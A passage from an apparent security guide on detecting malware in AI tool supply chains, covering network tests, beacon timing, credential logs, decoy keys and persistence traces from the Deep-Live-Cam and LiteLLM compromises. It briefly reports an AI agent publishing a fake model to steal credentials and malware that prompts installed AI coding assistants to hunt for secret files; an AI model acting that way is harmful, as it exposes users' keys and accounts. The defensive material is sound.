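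Servers that run AI models normally connect to Hugging Face, so the AI agent that published a fake Llama model in November 2026 could send stolen credentials there without the traffic standing out.

### Testing a face-swapping program without a network

A local face-swapping program avoids most of this confusion. Because it needs no outside server while it runs, a user can block the network and see whether anything tries to get out:

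1. Install the program on an isolated machine and use every feature once. Some models download only when the user first turns on a feature such as the face enhancer.
2. Close the program and record the machine's connections for a while. The operating system makes some of its own, for example to check the time and look for updates.
3. Block all outgoing connections and log every attempt.
4. Start the program and swap a face, then restart the computer and log in again.
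5. Find the process behind each attempt that was not in the earlier record.

Restarting matters because malware often arranges to start at login. The block should cover the whole machine, not only Python, because UNC6032's programs ran inside ordinary Windows processes and a rule for Python would have missed them. The built-in Windows firewall can block outgoing connections, but the firewall in the macOS settings controls only incoming ones, so Mac users need another program or a router that can block outgoing connections.

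If the face-swapping program works normally and the log shows no new connection attempts, that is good evidence that the program did not try to contact anyone during the test. An attempt does not prove that the program is malware, since it may be checking for an update or a missing model, but the user should be able to confirm the reason in the program's settings or source code.

Blocking network access can hide some of the malware's destinations, because malware that can't reach the first may never contact the second. A blocked copy of the Tensorlake malware might reveal an Ethereum gateway but not the controller. Blocking can also make malware easier to notice: ChainDrop tries gateways until one responds, so it would probably produce a burst of failed connections to dozens of them.

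Some malware avoids malicious activity on test machines. GRIMPULL stopped if it found signs of a virtual machine, if the screen had one of three common resolutions, or if the user was called "john" or "anna". A spare physical computer with a different username would have given a more reliable result when testing for it.

The test is much less useful for programs like LiteLLM that are built to contact other servers, because blocking the network stops them from working. The owner can instead allow connections only to the AI providers they use and log all other attempts. The LiteLLM malware sent stolen data to a server that had a name resembling LiteLLM's but would not have been on the list of allowed providers.

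### What to watch during installation

Installation requires network access, so the useful test is which process contacts which host. Pip should contact PyPI and any other server named in the dependency list, such as PyTorch's. If the list names source repositories, Git fetches them, usually from GitHub. Model files come later, from the addresses in the project's documentation.

In the attack on Deep-Live-Cam, a Python process started by pip read a Telegraph page, then contacted a visitor-counter service. Face-swapping software needs neither connection, so both would have been suspicious. The process name alone would not have helped, because pip is itself a Python program and starts other Python processes to build packages. An investigator would also need to know which process started which, which security software on company computers commonly records.

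The traffic was hard to notice because an installation would normally have visited Telegraph once and the counter once, among hundreds of legitimate requests.

A list of permitted hosts would have worked better than monitoring network traffic. If a company had allowed its machines to contact only PyPI, PyTorch's server, GitHub and its chosen model hub during installation, pip would still have downloaded the fake Requests package from GitHub. The loader would have run, but it could not have fetched the clipboard program from Telegraph. Unit 42 recommends the same kind of filter for automated build systems, allowing access only to the company's own package store and known deployment targets.

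A filter that recognizes only server names can't distinguish an attacker's uploads to GitHub from a programmer's ordinary ones. When ChainDrop can't reach its own domain, it uploads stolen data to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Unit 42 found 453 repositories across five accounts that matched ChainDrop's pattern.

### Destination and domain age

A connection to a known malicious address is strong evidence of malware, but lists of such addresses quickly go out of date and can also be too broad. ChainDrop's domains were behind Cloudflare, which receives traffic for many websites and passes it on. Blocking the IP addresses would have cut off unrelated sites that share them, without blocking the attacker's real server. Unit 42 therefore advises blocking by domain name.

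Defenders can use a domain's age to spot a malicious address that nobody has reported yet. Legitimate AI tools mostly use domains that have existed for years, while attackers often register new ones. ChainDrop's operator registered its replacement domain at 15:15 UTC on August 4, and Unit 42 saw the first connection 55 minutes later. UNC6032 advertised one of its fake websites on LinkedIn the day after registering the domain.

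Blocking every domain less than 30 days old would have stopped connections to ChainDrop's replacement domain, but not to the original, which the operator registered on May 22, more than ten weeks before the worm spread. If the rule checked only the main domain's age, it would also have missed UNC6032's controllers, which used free services that let anyone create a subdomain under an old domain. It would also have allowed connections to Telegraph, Telegram, GitHub and OpenAI.

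Malware can also keep its DNS lookups out of a company's DNS logs by sending them to a server other than the company's own. The Hacker News' *Stealer Backdoor Found in 3 Node-IPC Versions Targeting Developer Secrets* (2026) describes malicious releases of node-ipc, an npm package, that searched for cloud keys and the settings of AI coding tools. They used a public DNS service to find the attacker's server, then sent stolen data straight to it, hidden in DNS queries. A firewall rule that lets computers send DNS queries only to the company's server would have blocked these queries and logged the attempts.

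### Process, volume and connection fingerprints

The process that opens a connection is often a better clue than its destination. A browser may contact thousands of sites in a week, but a video player or a build tool should contact few. Microsoft's investigation of the fake job-interview projects began when its software detected Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript, repeatedly contacting related addresses. The analysts traced the chain of processes back to the projects that the programmers had opened. They also found that a request to Vercel, a legitimate hosting company, always came before the repeated contact with the attackers' servers.

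Attackers know that defenders look at process names, so some run their malware inside genuine programs. SesameOp ran inside a Visual Studio program, and UNC6032 started genuine Windows programs and replaced their contents in memory. Behavior that doesn't suit the program can still reveal the malware. For example, a Windows helper program that connects to Telegram deserves attention even though Microsoft made it.

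The amount of data is a weaker signal. Installing Deep-Live-Cam downloads well over a gigabyte of models and libraries, so a few more kilobytes of malicious code would not be noticeable. Uploads are more informative, because a local face-swapping program has almost nothing to send. A large upload soon after installation would be a strong warning, although stolen passwords or a wallet key would need only a very small one. Unit 42 notes that a recording of ChainDrop's traffic could prove that data had left a machine and show roughly how much, but nobody could read the data without the operator's private key.

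Investigators who look for the busiest computer can pick the wrong one. In the IcedID recording, healthy Windows computers produced far more traffic than the infected one because they regularly exchange login and directory information with the office's servers. The important signal was the infected computer's low-traffic contact every 302 seconds.

When a program opens an encrypted connection, it first sends an unencrypted list of the encryption methods and options it supports. Different software sends different lists, and monitoring tools condense each list into a short code called a connection fingerprint. JA3 and JA4 are two widely used schemes for doing this. A fingerprint typical of Python should be investigated if it comes from a computer in an accounts department where nobody uses Python.

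Connection fingerprinting is less useful on an AI developer's computer, where a malicious Python script may produce the same fingerprint as many legitimate ones. The fingerprint identifies the software that made the connection, often a common library, but not the connection's purpose. Researchers therefore combine it with other details. *Striking Back At Cobalt* (2025) uses machine learning to recognize Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that criminals also use. The paper assumes a defender who can record traffic but not read its contents, and it covers channels over both web traffic and DNS.

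### Can timing identify a beacon?

Suppose malware contacts its controller every 60 seconds on average. To make the pattern less obvious, it adds random variation, called jitter, of up to 10 percent to each interval, so that any length between 54 and 66 seconds is equally likely. For intervals spread evenly over a range of width *w*, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is *w*/√12.

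- Contacts in a day: 86,400 ÷ 60 = 1,440
- Standard deviation: 12 ÷ √12 ≈ 3.5 seconds
- Standard deviation as a share of the average: 3.5 ÷ 60 ≈ 6 percent

People do not use computers this regularly. If a person also visited a website once a minute on average, but at random moments, the time between visits would have a standard deviation of about 60 seconds, or 100 percent of the average. At 1,440 contacts a day, a program could tell the two patterns apart within the first hour.

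More jitter makes the beacon harder to recognize. If the malware varied its interval by up to 50 percent, the standard deviation would rise to about 17 seconds, or 29 percent of the average interval, but the beacon would still be far more regular than random visits. *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) makes the same point about real attack software, most of which has a jitter setting, and recommends that detectors examine the whole spread of intervals instead of one fixed value.

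RITA, a free tool for finding beacons, does this with records of who contacted whom and when. One of its measures, called Bowley skewness, tests whether the intervals are lopsided. It uses the quartiles *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and *Q*₃, the values below which a quarter, half and three-quarters of the intervals fall:

(*Q*₁ + *Q*₃ − 2*Q*₂) ÷ (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁)

In the example with 10 percent jitter, the quartiles are 57, 60 and 63 seconds, so the skewness is (57 + 63 − 120) ÷ 6 = 0. The random visits would have quartiles of about 17, 42 and 83 seconds and a skewness of about 0.26. Evenly distributed jitter therefore does not hide a beacon from this measure, and a single long delay barely changes the skewness. According to *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, guidelines from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, treat a RITA score of 0.8 or more as a reason to act.

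Calling home less often is a better way for malware to avoid detection. Malware that calls home once an hour makes only 24 contacts a day, or fewer if it runs on a laptop that is closed at night. A monitoring system may then need several days of records to distinguish a pattern from chance.

Timing calculations also can't show whether the program is malicious. A harmless update checker might contact its developer's server every 60 seconds, which is also 1,440 contacts a day. Its programmer may have added 10 percent jitter so that thousands of copies don't contact the server at the same moment, which gives the same standard deviation of 3.5 seconds and the same skewness of zero. Both programs send a small request and usually receive a small reply that there is nothing new. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out which process is responsible, who owns the server, and whether the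 program's source code explains the contact.

Traffic from AI agents can also confuse systems built to detect intrusions. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* studies this problem in agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. An office that adopts such agents can expect more automated traffic at regular intervals, and may need to change its threshold for treating traffic as suspicious.

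A malicious beacon may contact a legitimate service. Part of the Tensorlake malware repeatedly contacted GitHub to check whether a stolen access token still worked. The timing of these requests would have looked suspicious, even though GitHub would have seemed a harmless destination.

### How many false alarms would a detector raise?

Like model scanners, beacon detectors examine far more harmless cases than malicious ones, so even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an office has 500 computers that each contact 400 different destinations a day, giving the detector 200,000 pairs of computer and destination to judge. If one pair is a real beacon and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless pairs, the security staff will get about 200 false alarms a day. Even if the detector never missed a beacon, only about 0.5 percent of the alarms would be correct.

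A second signal can sharply reduce this number. If one in 20 of the false alarms involves a destination that only one computer contacts, and the staff check only those destinations, ten false alarms remain. The second signal helps less when harmless software tends to produce both signals. For example, an AI tool that only one employee uses might regularly check for updates on a server that no other computer contacts. A filter can also remove the real attack, for example if several employees have installed the same malicious package.

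Checking a single home computer is easier. If the computer contacts 400 destinations a day, the same detector would wrongly flag one every two or three days. If only a face-swapping program is running and the network is blocked, there might be almost no destinations to check, so this test is more useful here than a sophisticated detector.

### Malware that does not need to call home again

A search for beacons would have found nothing on a computer infected through Deep-Live-Cam, because the clipboard program didn't need a controller. The blocked-network test would have missed the infection for the same reason if the user had installed Deep-Live-Cam with the network on and started recording only after the loader had finished.

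Logs from the time of installation could still have revealed the attack. Someone who learned about it in mid-September could have searched them for a Python process that contacted Telegraph and then the counter service, provided the logs covered September 8 and recorded both the process and the server name. Most home users keep no such logs. A company might have them, unless an employee installed the program on a laptop outside the company's network and the laptop did not log its own connections.

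## Which login and credential records reveal a compromise?

The most useful records show someone using a genuine credential in a way its owner would not, such as publishing a release that doesn't match the source code or using a cloud key from an unfamiliar network. Login records are less useful because a thief with a stolen session or token doesn't need to log in.

GitHub, PyPI and the cloud companies keep these records on their own systems, so the records may exist even when a home computer has no network log. Malware on that computer can't edit them, but a thief with enough permissions on an account can delete some of them, as the LiteLLM attacker did in October 2026.

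Maintainers can check the accounts they use to change and release a program, while users can check the machine they installed it on and every account whose credentials were on it.

### Why a stolen session passes two-factor authentication

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often a code from a phone. A website normally asks for it only at login:

1. The user enters the password and the code.
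2. The website gives the browser a session cookie, a long random string.
3. The browser sends the cookie with every later request, and the website accepts it instead of the password and code.

Anyone who copies the cookie from a logged-in session can use that session from another computer. Because the session is still valid, the website doesn't require a code and may not record a new login. Some services detect that a session has moved to another network and require the user to log in again, but others let the thief continue.

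Programs have the same weakness. GitHub CLI, a program for using GitHub from the command line, has its user log in once on the website, then saves an OAuth token, a string that lets a program use an account without the password. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that these tokens also bypass the extra two-factor check that GitHub's website requires before sensitive changes.

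Thieves have used such tokens on a large scale. In August 2025, attackers published eight malicious versions of Nx, a build tool on npm, that stole developers' credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* reports that in a second wave, thieves used stolen credentials, especially GitHub CLI tokens, to rename private repositories and make them public. They then copied the repositories into other hijacked accounts, so making the originals private again could not undo the exposure. An alert about logins from new devices would probably have missed this, but GitHub records when a repository becomes public.

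Besides logins, maintainers should therefore check GitHub's security log for new SSH keys, access tokens and permissions for outside applications. A thief may add one of these to keep access after a stolen session expires. An unfamiliar application may look like an ordinary coding tool, so its name matters less than whether the account owner remembers approving it.

Okta's *litellm supply chain attack an explainer for identity pros* recommends short-lived tokens that work only for the program that received them. With DPoP, one such system, the program signs each request with its private key, and the server rejects a token that arrives without a matching signature. Someone who copies only the token can't use it elsewhere. DPoP offers less protection while malware is still running on the original machine, because the malware might be able to use the key there.

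### What the records show about Deep-Live-Cam

The attacker could have used a stolen session, token or SSH key to get into the Deep-Live-Cam maintainer's account despite two-factor authentication. SafeDep found that the public records cannot show which one it was.

GitHub's public record of the push shows the time and the account, but not the device, network or credential used. The commit's author fields are unreliable because the person making a commit can enter any name and email address.

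The missing signature is only a weak clue. GitHub signs changes that people make in its web editor, so the attacker probably pushed this one with a token or an SSH key. But someone who stole a login session may be able to add a new SSH key to the account and push with that. Such a key might have appeared in the account's private security log. Since the maintainer could not rule out any of these credentials, changing both the password and the keys was sensible.

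A project can make unsigned commits more informative by signing all its own commits and having GitHub reject unsigned ones. An attacker would then also need a signing key that GitHub accepts for the account. Maintainers could also set up an alert for changes to the dependency list, which might have exposed the attack on Deep-Live-Cam hours earlier.

Public records can reveal more when an attacker bypasses the source code. For example, the two malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 had no matching GitHub tags. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* also describes public records of a LiteLLM maintainer's account making 70 private repositories public in three minutes and 14 seconds. The account went through them in roughly alphabetical batches, which suggests a script.

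Boost Security examined 123 of the accounts that flooded the public warning about those releases with comments, and found that 52 were at least six years old. Many seemed to belong to real developers, and an infostealer had probably taken their session tokens. A comment that the account's owner did not write can therefore be the first visible sign that the owner's computer is infected.

The available build logs do not show how the attackers stole the publishing token. LiteLLM's security-test job used the Trivy scanner and had access to more than 230 secrets, but every run that Boost Security sampled had installed a clean version of Trivy. The malicious version may have run on a developer's computer or in another build.

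### How an attacker published LiteLLM 1.107.0

On October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The attack began with a key that the company had exposed almost five months earlier.

On May 27, a configuration file in one of LiteLLM's public repositories exposed the master key to the internal LiteLLM Agent Platform. Staff quickly noticed the mistake, replaced the commit, and identified the exposed keys they needed to revoke, but they never revoked the master key.

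The platform was an experimental system in which AI agents proposed code changes on GitHub, so it needed a GitHub token. It used the GitHub CLI token of an owner of the company's GitHub organization, although LiteLLM could have created a separate account for it with few permissions. On October 10, the attacker entered the platform with the master key and took the owner's token, which gave them control of all the company's repositories.

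The attacker then added branches to internal repositories, with automated scripts that collected whatever secrets the build system made available, including two engineers' GitHub CLI tokens. Wang reports that the attacker also got into other internal systems, where they looked mainly for keys to paid AI models.

To publish the malware, the attacker first proposed a change to the repository that controls releases, so that the release process would take LiteLLM's code from a different source. The change needed an approval that the attacker could not get, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and push the change directly. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the new source was called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen.

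The attacker still needed one more approval. Normally, an authorized engineer starts a release and a special account approves it from one particular device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to release more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Help Net Security reports that the attacker then used a third account to delete records of the process, which left investigators with fewer logs.

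| Time on October 21 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39:51 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| By about 11:46 | Several security companies have detected the attack |
| 11:46:56 | Docker images with the malware become available |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI stops offering it |
| 13:51 | The images become unavailable from GitHub's container registry |
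| 14:20 | LiteLLM removes the images from Docker Hub |

The release was on PyPI for an hour and 43 minutes, and the images were on Docker Hub for about two and a half hours. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* says that security companies spotted the attack within six minutes of publication. But it was before five in the morning in California, and LiteLLM did not learn of the problem for more than an hour. Removing the Docker images took longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to the registry.

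The malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0 ran whenever Python started. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) identifies an infostealer and a separate backdoor. The backdoor was a loader that found its server through a dead drop, a file on GitHub, then requested new code every hour. Ankura (2026) reports that researchers saw only test values in the file before GitHub removed it. The attacker had therefore built a command-and-control channel, but no one has documented its use against victims. Nobody has established a link to the group behind the March attack.

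Early news reports give a different origin for the stolen tokens. LiteLLM first thought the attacker had entered an internal deployment through a recently patched flaw and found the tokens in its logs. Investigators had discovered an unexpected user account in that deployment, and LiteLLM knew that Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in a response. Wang's October 23 account replaced this explanation, and LiteLLM now describes parts of its first report as inaccurate or incomplete. Even so, a log that stores full responses may contain working credentials.

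The attacker had the owner's token for 11 days before the release and left new branches and automated runs in internal repositories during that time. At some point before the release, they also turned off the restrictions on the release repository. That change should have been the easiest to notice because few legitimate tasks require it, and the company could have set up an alert to someone outside the GitHub organization.

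### Which of LiteLLM's safeguards held?

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists most of the safeguards in the table, and LiteLLM announced the isolated build environments in March.

| Safeguard | What happened in October | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Private release repository with restricted changes | It blocked the first attempt, but the owner's token could turn off the restrictions | Only briefly |
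| Approval from one office device | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week | Not in force |
| Short-lived PyPI credentials | PyPI accepted the release because it came from the genuine release process | No |
| Signed Docker images | The release process signed the malicious images | No |
| Docker version tags that cannot change | Older version tags still led to clean images, but "latest" led to the malware | Yes, for users who had chosen an older version |
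| Isolated build environments | The attacker still obtained two engineers' tokens through internal builds | Not enough |

An owner's account could change or remove most of these safeguards. Even requiring the office device might not have stopped the attack, because the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove that requirement too. Wang believes the attacker used several people's tokens to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the audit log. Relaxing the rule therefore made the attack harder to notice, but the attack may have been possible anyway.

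After the attack, LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organization except one trusted account. In November it replaced its stored signing key with "keyless" signing, in which the release process gets a short-lived certificate each time, so there is no permanent key to steal. Keyless signing would not have prevented the October release, because the attacker controlled the process that would have requested the certificate.

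Unlike the two malicious March releases, version 1.107.0 had an official tag on GitHub, so outsiders had to compare the package file by file with its source to find the malware. The build records for the Docker image also contained the lookalike repository's name, with an extra hyphen that a person could easily overlook but software requiring an exact match would catch.

### Short-lived credentials and stored tokens

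A stored publishing token works from any computer until somebody revokes it or it expires. PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishing, works as follows when a project uses GitHub:

1. The maintainers tell PyPI which repository and which automated script may publish the package.
2. When that script runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement that identifies both.
3. PyPI checks the statement and issues a publishing token that expires after 15 minutes.
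4. The script uses the token to upload the release.

An attacker who finds this token in an old log can't use it. To publish malware, the attacker has to steal a token during those 15 minutes or get the genuine release process to publish the malware. The second method is harder than copying a stored token, but attackers have succeeded with it several times.

| | Stored token | Short-lived credential |
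|---|---|---|
| What the attacker usually needs | A copy of the token | Influence over the release process |
| Likely evidence | A release with no matching build, and perhaps no source tag | A real build with an altered script, source or cache |
| Examples | LiteLLM in March 2026; the last two malicious Ultralytics versions | LiteLLM in October 2026; the first two malicious Ultralytics versions; openapi-react-query-codegen |

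Short-lived credentials are still the better choice because they remove one easy route for attackers and usually leave more evidence. But malware published with them can look more legitimate than malware uploaded with a stolen token. Maintainers need to protect the release scripts and the accounts that can change them as carefully as they would a stored token. They also need to delete old tokens, which Ultralytics had not done.

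### Key files, cloud accounts and new containers

The infostealer in LiteLLM 1.107.0 looked for cloud credentials, SSH keys, browser passwords and cookies, and login files for AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude. A face-swapping program needs none of these, so if its Python process opens the browser's password store, the owner should assume theft until they find another explanation.

Many home computers have no record of which programs read a file. Windows, for example, does not log file reads unless the owner turns on auditing for those files. Security software on company computers often already monitors password stores and key files.

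Access to cloud keys is a weaker sign of compromise on an AI developer's computer, where many legitimate Python scripts use them, but few of those scripts have a reason to open browser cookies. The name of the process can also mislead investigators. The malicious Nx versions prompted AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, to search for sensitive files, so a log might have shown a trusted coding assistant reading a key. To recognize the attack, an investigator would have needed to know which program started the assistant and what instructions the assistant received.

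Cloud records can reveal a theft that the computer did not log. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of LiteLLM version 1.107.0. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use. PyPI had removed the release more than two and a half hours earlier.

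Wiz had seen similar activity after the March attack. According to Assured Intelligence (2026), thieves first checked that stolen credentials worked, then used them from separate servers to explore cloud accounts, misuse GitHub's automated scripts and run commands inside containers. Some of this began within 24 hours of the theft.

The owner of a cloud key can check its logs for requests from an unfamiliar network and for types of request it has not been used for before. Either can be harmless, since the owner may have used a VPN, moved a program to a rented server or begun a new project. Both together are harder to explain innocently, especially if someone first used the key only to look up its account and permissions.

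Thieves may sell stolen credentials or return to them months later, so a week without suspicious activity does not prove that the credentials are safe. Help Net Security reports that in August 2026 the security company Hudson Rock analyzed a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Owners should revoke exposed credentials without waiting for evidence that someone has used them.

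New accounts and containers can show that a thief wants to keep access. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* advises users of the March releases to check their Kubernetes clusters for pods (groups of one or more containers) that the attackers created. The owner should trace each new account or container to the person or process that created it, because unfamiliar names are an unreliable guide. The unexpected account in LiteLLM's deployment had an innocuous name, and a busy cluster creates many pods automatically.

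### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key that no legitimate program uses. The owner puts it where an infostealer is likely to look and links it to a service that sends an alert when somebody tries it. The key should not give access to anything valuable. It also needs to be different on every machine, so that an alert identifies the machine it was stolen from.

A decoy should raise few false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. But a security scanner may test every key it finds, or an AI coding agent may try the decoy when a real key fails. The owner can reduce these false alarms by keeping the decoy separate from the default credentials and telling colleagues that it exists.

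The chance of detection depends on how many keys the thief tests. Suppose a thief steals *n* keys, of which *d* are decoys, and tests *k* of them at random. The chance of triggering at least one alert is

1 − C(*n* − *d*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If one of ten keys is a decoy and the thief tests four, the chance is 1 − 126 ÷ 210, or 40 percent. With three decoys among the ten keys, it rises to 1 − 35 ÷ 210, or about 83 percent. Software that tests every stolen key would trigger even a single decoy.

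Real thieves do not choose at random, and may want only cryptocurrency wallets or may recognize a common type of decoy and avoid it. An alert also comes after the theft, perhaps weeks later. A decoy would not have detected the malware from Deep-Live-Cam, because the recovered clipboard program did not steal keys.

### An invented log from a face-swapping workstation

The following fictional log combines records made after someone installs a face-swapping program. They come from a workstation, a cloud account, GitHub and a decoy service. The owner normally uses the cloud key only to store pictures.

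| Time (UTC) | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 19:14:05 | Workstation | Pip starts a Python process to build a package from source |
| 19:14:09 | Workstation | The process opens the browser's cookie and password files |
| 19:14:10 | Workstation | The process opens a file of cloud keys and GitHub CLI's saved token |
| 19:14:13 | Workstation | The process sends 240 kilobytes to a four-day-old domain |
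| 19:31:40 | Workstation | The face-swapping program starts and opens the webcam |
| 21:47:16 | Cloud account | Someone uses the owner's key from a hosting company's network |
| 21:47:19 | Cloud account | Someone uses the same key to request a list of AI models |
| 21:52:03 | GitHub | Someone uses the GitHub CLI token to make a private repository public, with no new login |
| 21:58:30 | Decoy service | Someone tries a decoy key stored only on this workstation |

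The records have to use the same time zone before anyone can compare them. LiteLLM's first notice gave the time of the October attack as 4:00 AM PST (12:00 UTC), about 20 minutes after the malicious package appeared on PyPI. California was still on daylight saving time, so the intended time was probably 11:00 UTC. In the fictional log, a one-hour error would not change the order of the theft and the cloud requests, but a three-hour error would.

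The first record is normal, because some face-swapping programs depend on packages that pip has to build. The activity four seconds later is suspicious, because building a package does not require browser passwords or cookies. A backup program or virus scanner might open those files, but pip would not normally start either one. The process then opens two more kinds of credentials, so the access is less likely to be accidental.

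These records show that the process could have read the credentials, but not that the credentials left the computer. The upload three seconds later makes theft the best explanation. Even if encryption hides what was sent, 240 kilobytes is enough for many passwords and keys, and a package build has little reason to send that much data to a new domain.

The webcam record is harmless because the user has just started a program that needs the camera. It would have been suspicious at 19:14, before the program was running. The working face-swap may also reassure the user, although the installation has already exposed their credentials.

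At 21:47 the cloud key is used from another network. If the owner was not using a VPN and had not put the key on a rented server, somebody else probably has it. The request for AI models makes this more likely, because the owner uses the key only for pictures. The request also resembles what Wiz saw after the October attack on LiteLLM.

The thief already has a token, so GitHub records no new login and two-factor authentication does not stop them from making the repository public. The owner might have made the change themselves, but they should be able to remember doing so. If they did not, GitHub's record of the change links a second stolen credential to the files the Python process opened at 19:14.

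The cloud key and the GitHub token might have leaked from another computer where the owner had also saved them. The decoy existed only on this workstation, so its alert means somebody almost certainly copied it from there. An earlier infection could have taken it, but the file access and upload make the package build the most likely source. The owner would then compare the build's process record with the dependency list to find the package responsible.

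From the cloud and GitHub records alone, the owner could tell that someone had stolen credentials, but not which program took them. The workstation's records alone would give strong evidence of theft but would not show whether anyone had used the credentials. If the program had been the altered Deep-Live-Cam, the cloud and GitHub accounts would probably have shown nothing unusual.

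## How can you tell whether a machine is already affected?

The most reliable evidence is the record of what was installed on the machine and when. If the malicious version never reached the machine, there is nothing to clean up. If it did and probably ran, the owner should treat the machine's passwords and keys as stolen, even if a search for leftover files finds nothing. Such a search can confirm an infection but can't rule one out, because an infostealer may not leave any files behind.

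### Was the machine exposed?

Deep-Live-Cam's altered dependency list was on the main branch from 15:58:54 UTC on September 8, 2026, to 01:37:35 UTC on September 9. That was 8:58 a.m. to 6:37 p.m. on September 8 in California, and 5:58 p.m. on September 8 to 3:37 a.m. on September 9 in Berlin. The relevant time is when the user downloaded or updated the project, not when they installed it.

| What the user did | Did they get the altered list? | Could the loader have run? |
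|---|---|---|
| Downloaded the program in August and changed nothing afterwards | No | No |
| Downloaded it in California at 7 p.m. on September 8 (02:00 UTC) | No | No |
| Downloaded it in Berlin at 2 a.m. on September 9 (00:00 UTC) and installed it on September 20 | Yes | Yes on Windows or macOS, if the false package was still online |
| Updated an older copy during the window but did not run pip again | Yes | Not yet |
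| Built a Linux container image during the window | Yes | No, because the loader stops on Linux |

Someone who doesn't remember the time can open requirements.txt and look for an entry that fetches Requests from a GitHub repository. A later update of the program will have removed that entry, but other records may remain. If the user copied the project with Git, Git's local history of updates (the reflog) shows whether the copy ever included the malicious commit, 7895c547, though Git may discard this history after 90 days. Pip also records the source of any package it installs from a repository, and its "freeze" command displays it.

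Restoring an old backup can bring the problem back. A backup of the project folder may contain the altered list, and a backup of the whole user account may contain the clipboard program. A saved Python environment is less dangerous in this case, because pip ran the malicious setup script during the build and does not normally copy such scripts into the environment.

A Docker image can still contain LiteLLM 1.82.8 months after PyPI removed the release. LiteLLM warns that anyone who built an image during the attack without specifying a LiteLLM version may be affected. If the build installed 1.82.8, the image would include the malicious startup file, and each container made from it would run the payload when Python started.

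Pip can show which version of LiteLLM is installed now, but not which one was there in March. A company needs its build logs to find that out. LiteLLM's notice includes scripts from users that search these logs on GitHub and GitLab for the two malicious versions. By default, the scripts cover 08:00 to 12:44 UTC on the day they are run, so the user has to change the date to March 24. The end time should also be later, because the malware was available until about 13:11, judging by PyPI's figures. A safer limit is 16:00, which the notice gives as the end of the risky period. The scripts skip any log they cannot open, so they may report "No matches found" without having checked every build.

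### Where malware arranges to start again

"Persistence" is the security term for changes that let malware start again after a restart. On Windows, the Run key lists programs to start when a user logs in. On macOS, a LaunchAgent settings file can do the same. On Linux, malware often registers a background service with systemd, which starts and supervises services. Python's .pth files work on all three systems, but only when somebody starts Python.

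The table gives the main traces that SafeDep, Datadog Security Labs and Ion and colleagues published.

| Malware | What starts it again | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam, Windows | A Run value called `SysHelper` | `%LOCALAPPDATA%\WindowsHelper\sys.pyw` |
| Deep-Live-Cam, macOS | `~/Library/LaunchAgents/com.user.syshelper.plist` | `~/Library/Application Support/HowToFind/sys.py` |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | `~/.config/systemd/user/sysmon.service`; in version 1.82.8 also `litellm_init.pth` in Python's `site-packages` folder | `~/.config/sysmon/sysmon.py`, `/tmp/pglog` and `/tmp/.pg_state`; on Kubernetes, pods with names beginning `node-setup-` |
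| UNC6032, Windows | A Run value called `Dropbox` that starts `Launcher.exe`; FROSTRIFT can add another, named after its own file | `C:\winsystem`; folders called `Launcher`, `python`, `pythonw` and `ffplay` in `%APPDATA%`; keystrokes in `%TEMP%\Log.tmp` |

The Run values, LaunchAgent and systemd service each belong to one user account, so an administrator who searches from another account may miss them. The .pth file can be in any of several places, because many computers have more than one copy of Python and a separate environment for each project. LiteLLM's sample search command checks only one Python 3.13 folder. The file is 34,628 bytes, according to *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026).

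Some of these names also belong to harmless software. Sysmon is a genuine Microsoft monitoring tool, and pip may create a `Python` folder in `%APPDATA%` when a user installs packages. The contents are a better guide than the name. In UNC6032's version of that folder, a legitimate program called `python.exe` loads a malicious library beside it, `avcodec-61.dll`, at startup. A scanner that checks only `python.exe` would find nothing wrong.

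### Why updating the program is not enough

The correction to Deep-Live-Cam changed the project's dependency list, but it could not delete the script that the loader had saved elsewhere on a user's disk, or the entry that starts it. On a Mac, the LaunchAgent causes macOS to restart the script if it is stopped, so the user has to unload the LaunchAgent before stopping the script.

Similarly, replacing LiteLLM 1.82.8 with a clean version should remove its .pth file but not the background service, which is outside Python's folders.

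Other malware hides in the user's own projects. VentureBeat reports that the worm that reached Mistral AI's packages in May 2026 left files in project folders, and that these files remain after the user uninstalls the package. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) describes similar files from a worm that spread through the npm packages keyv and cacheable that August, apparently the one Unit 42 calls ChainDrop. They were settings for Claude Code and Visual Studio Code that ran the malware when a person or an AI agent opened the folder in either tool. Marinho points out that opening the folder could infect a security engineer who had copied the project only to investigate it.

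### What does a clean search prove?

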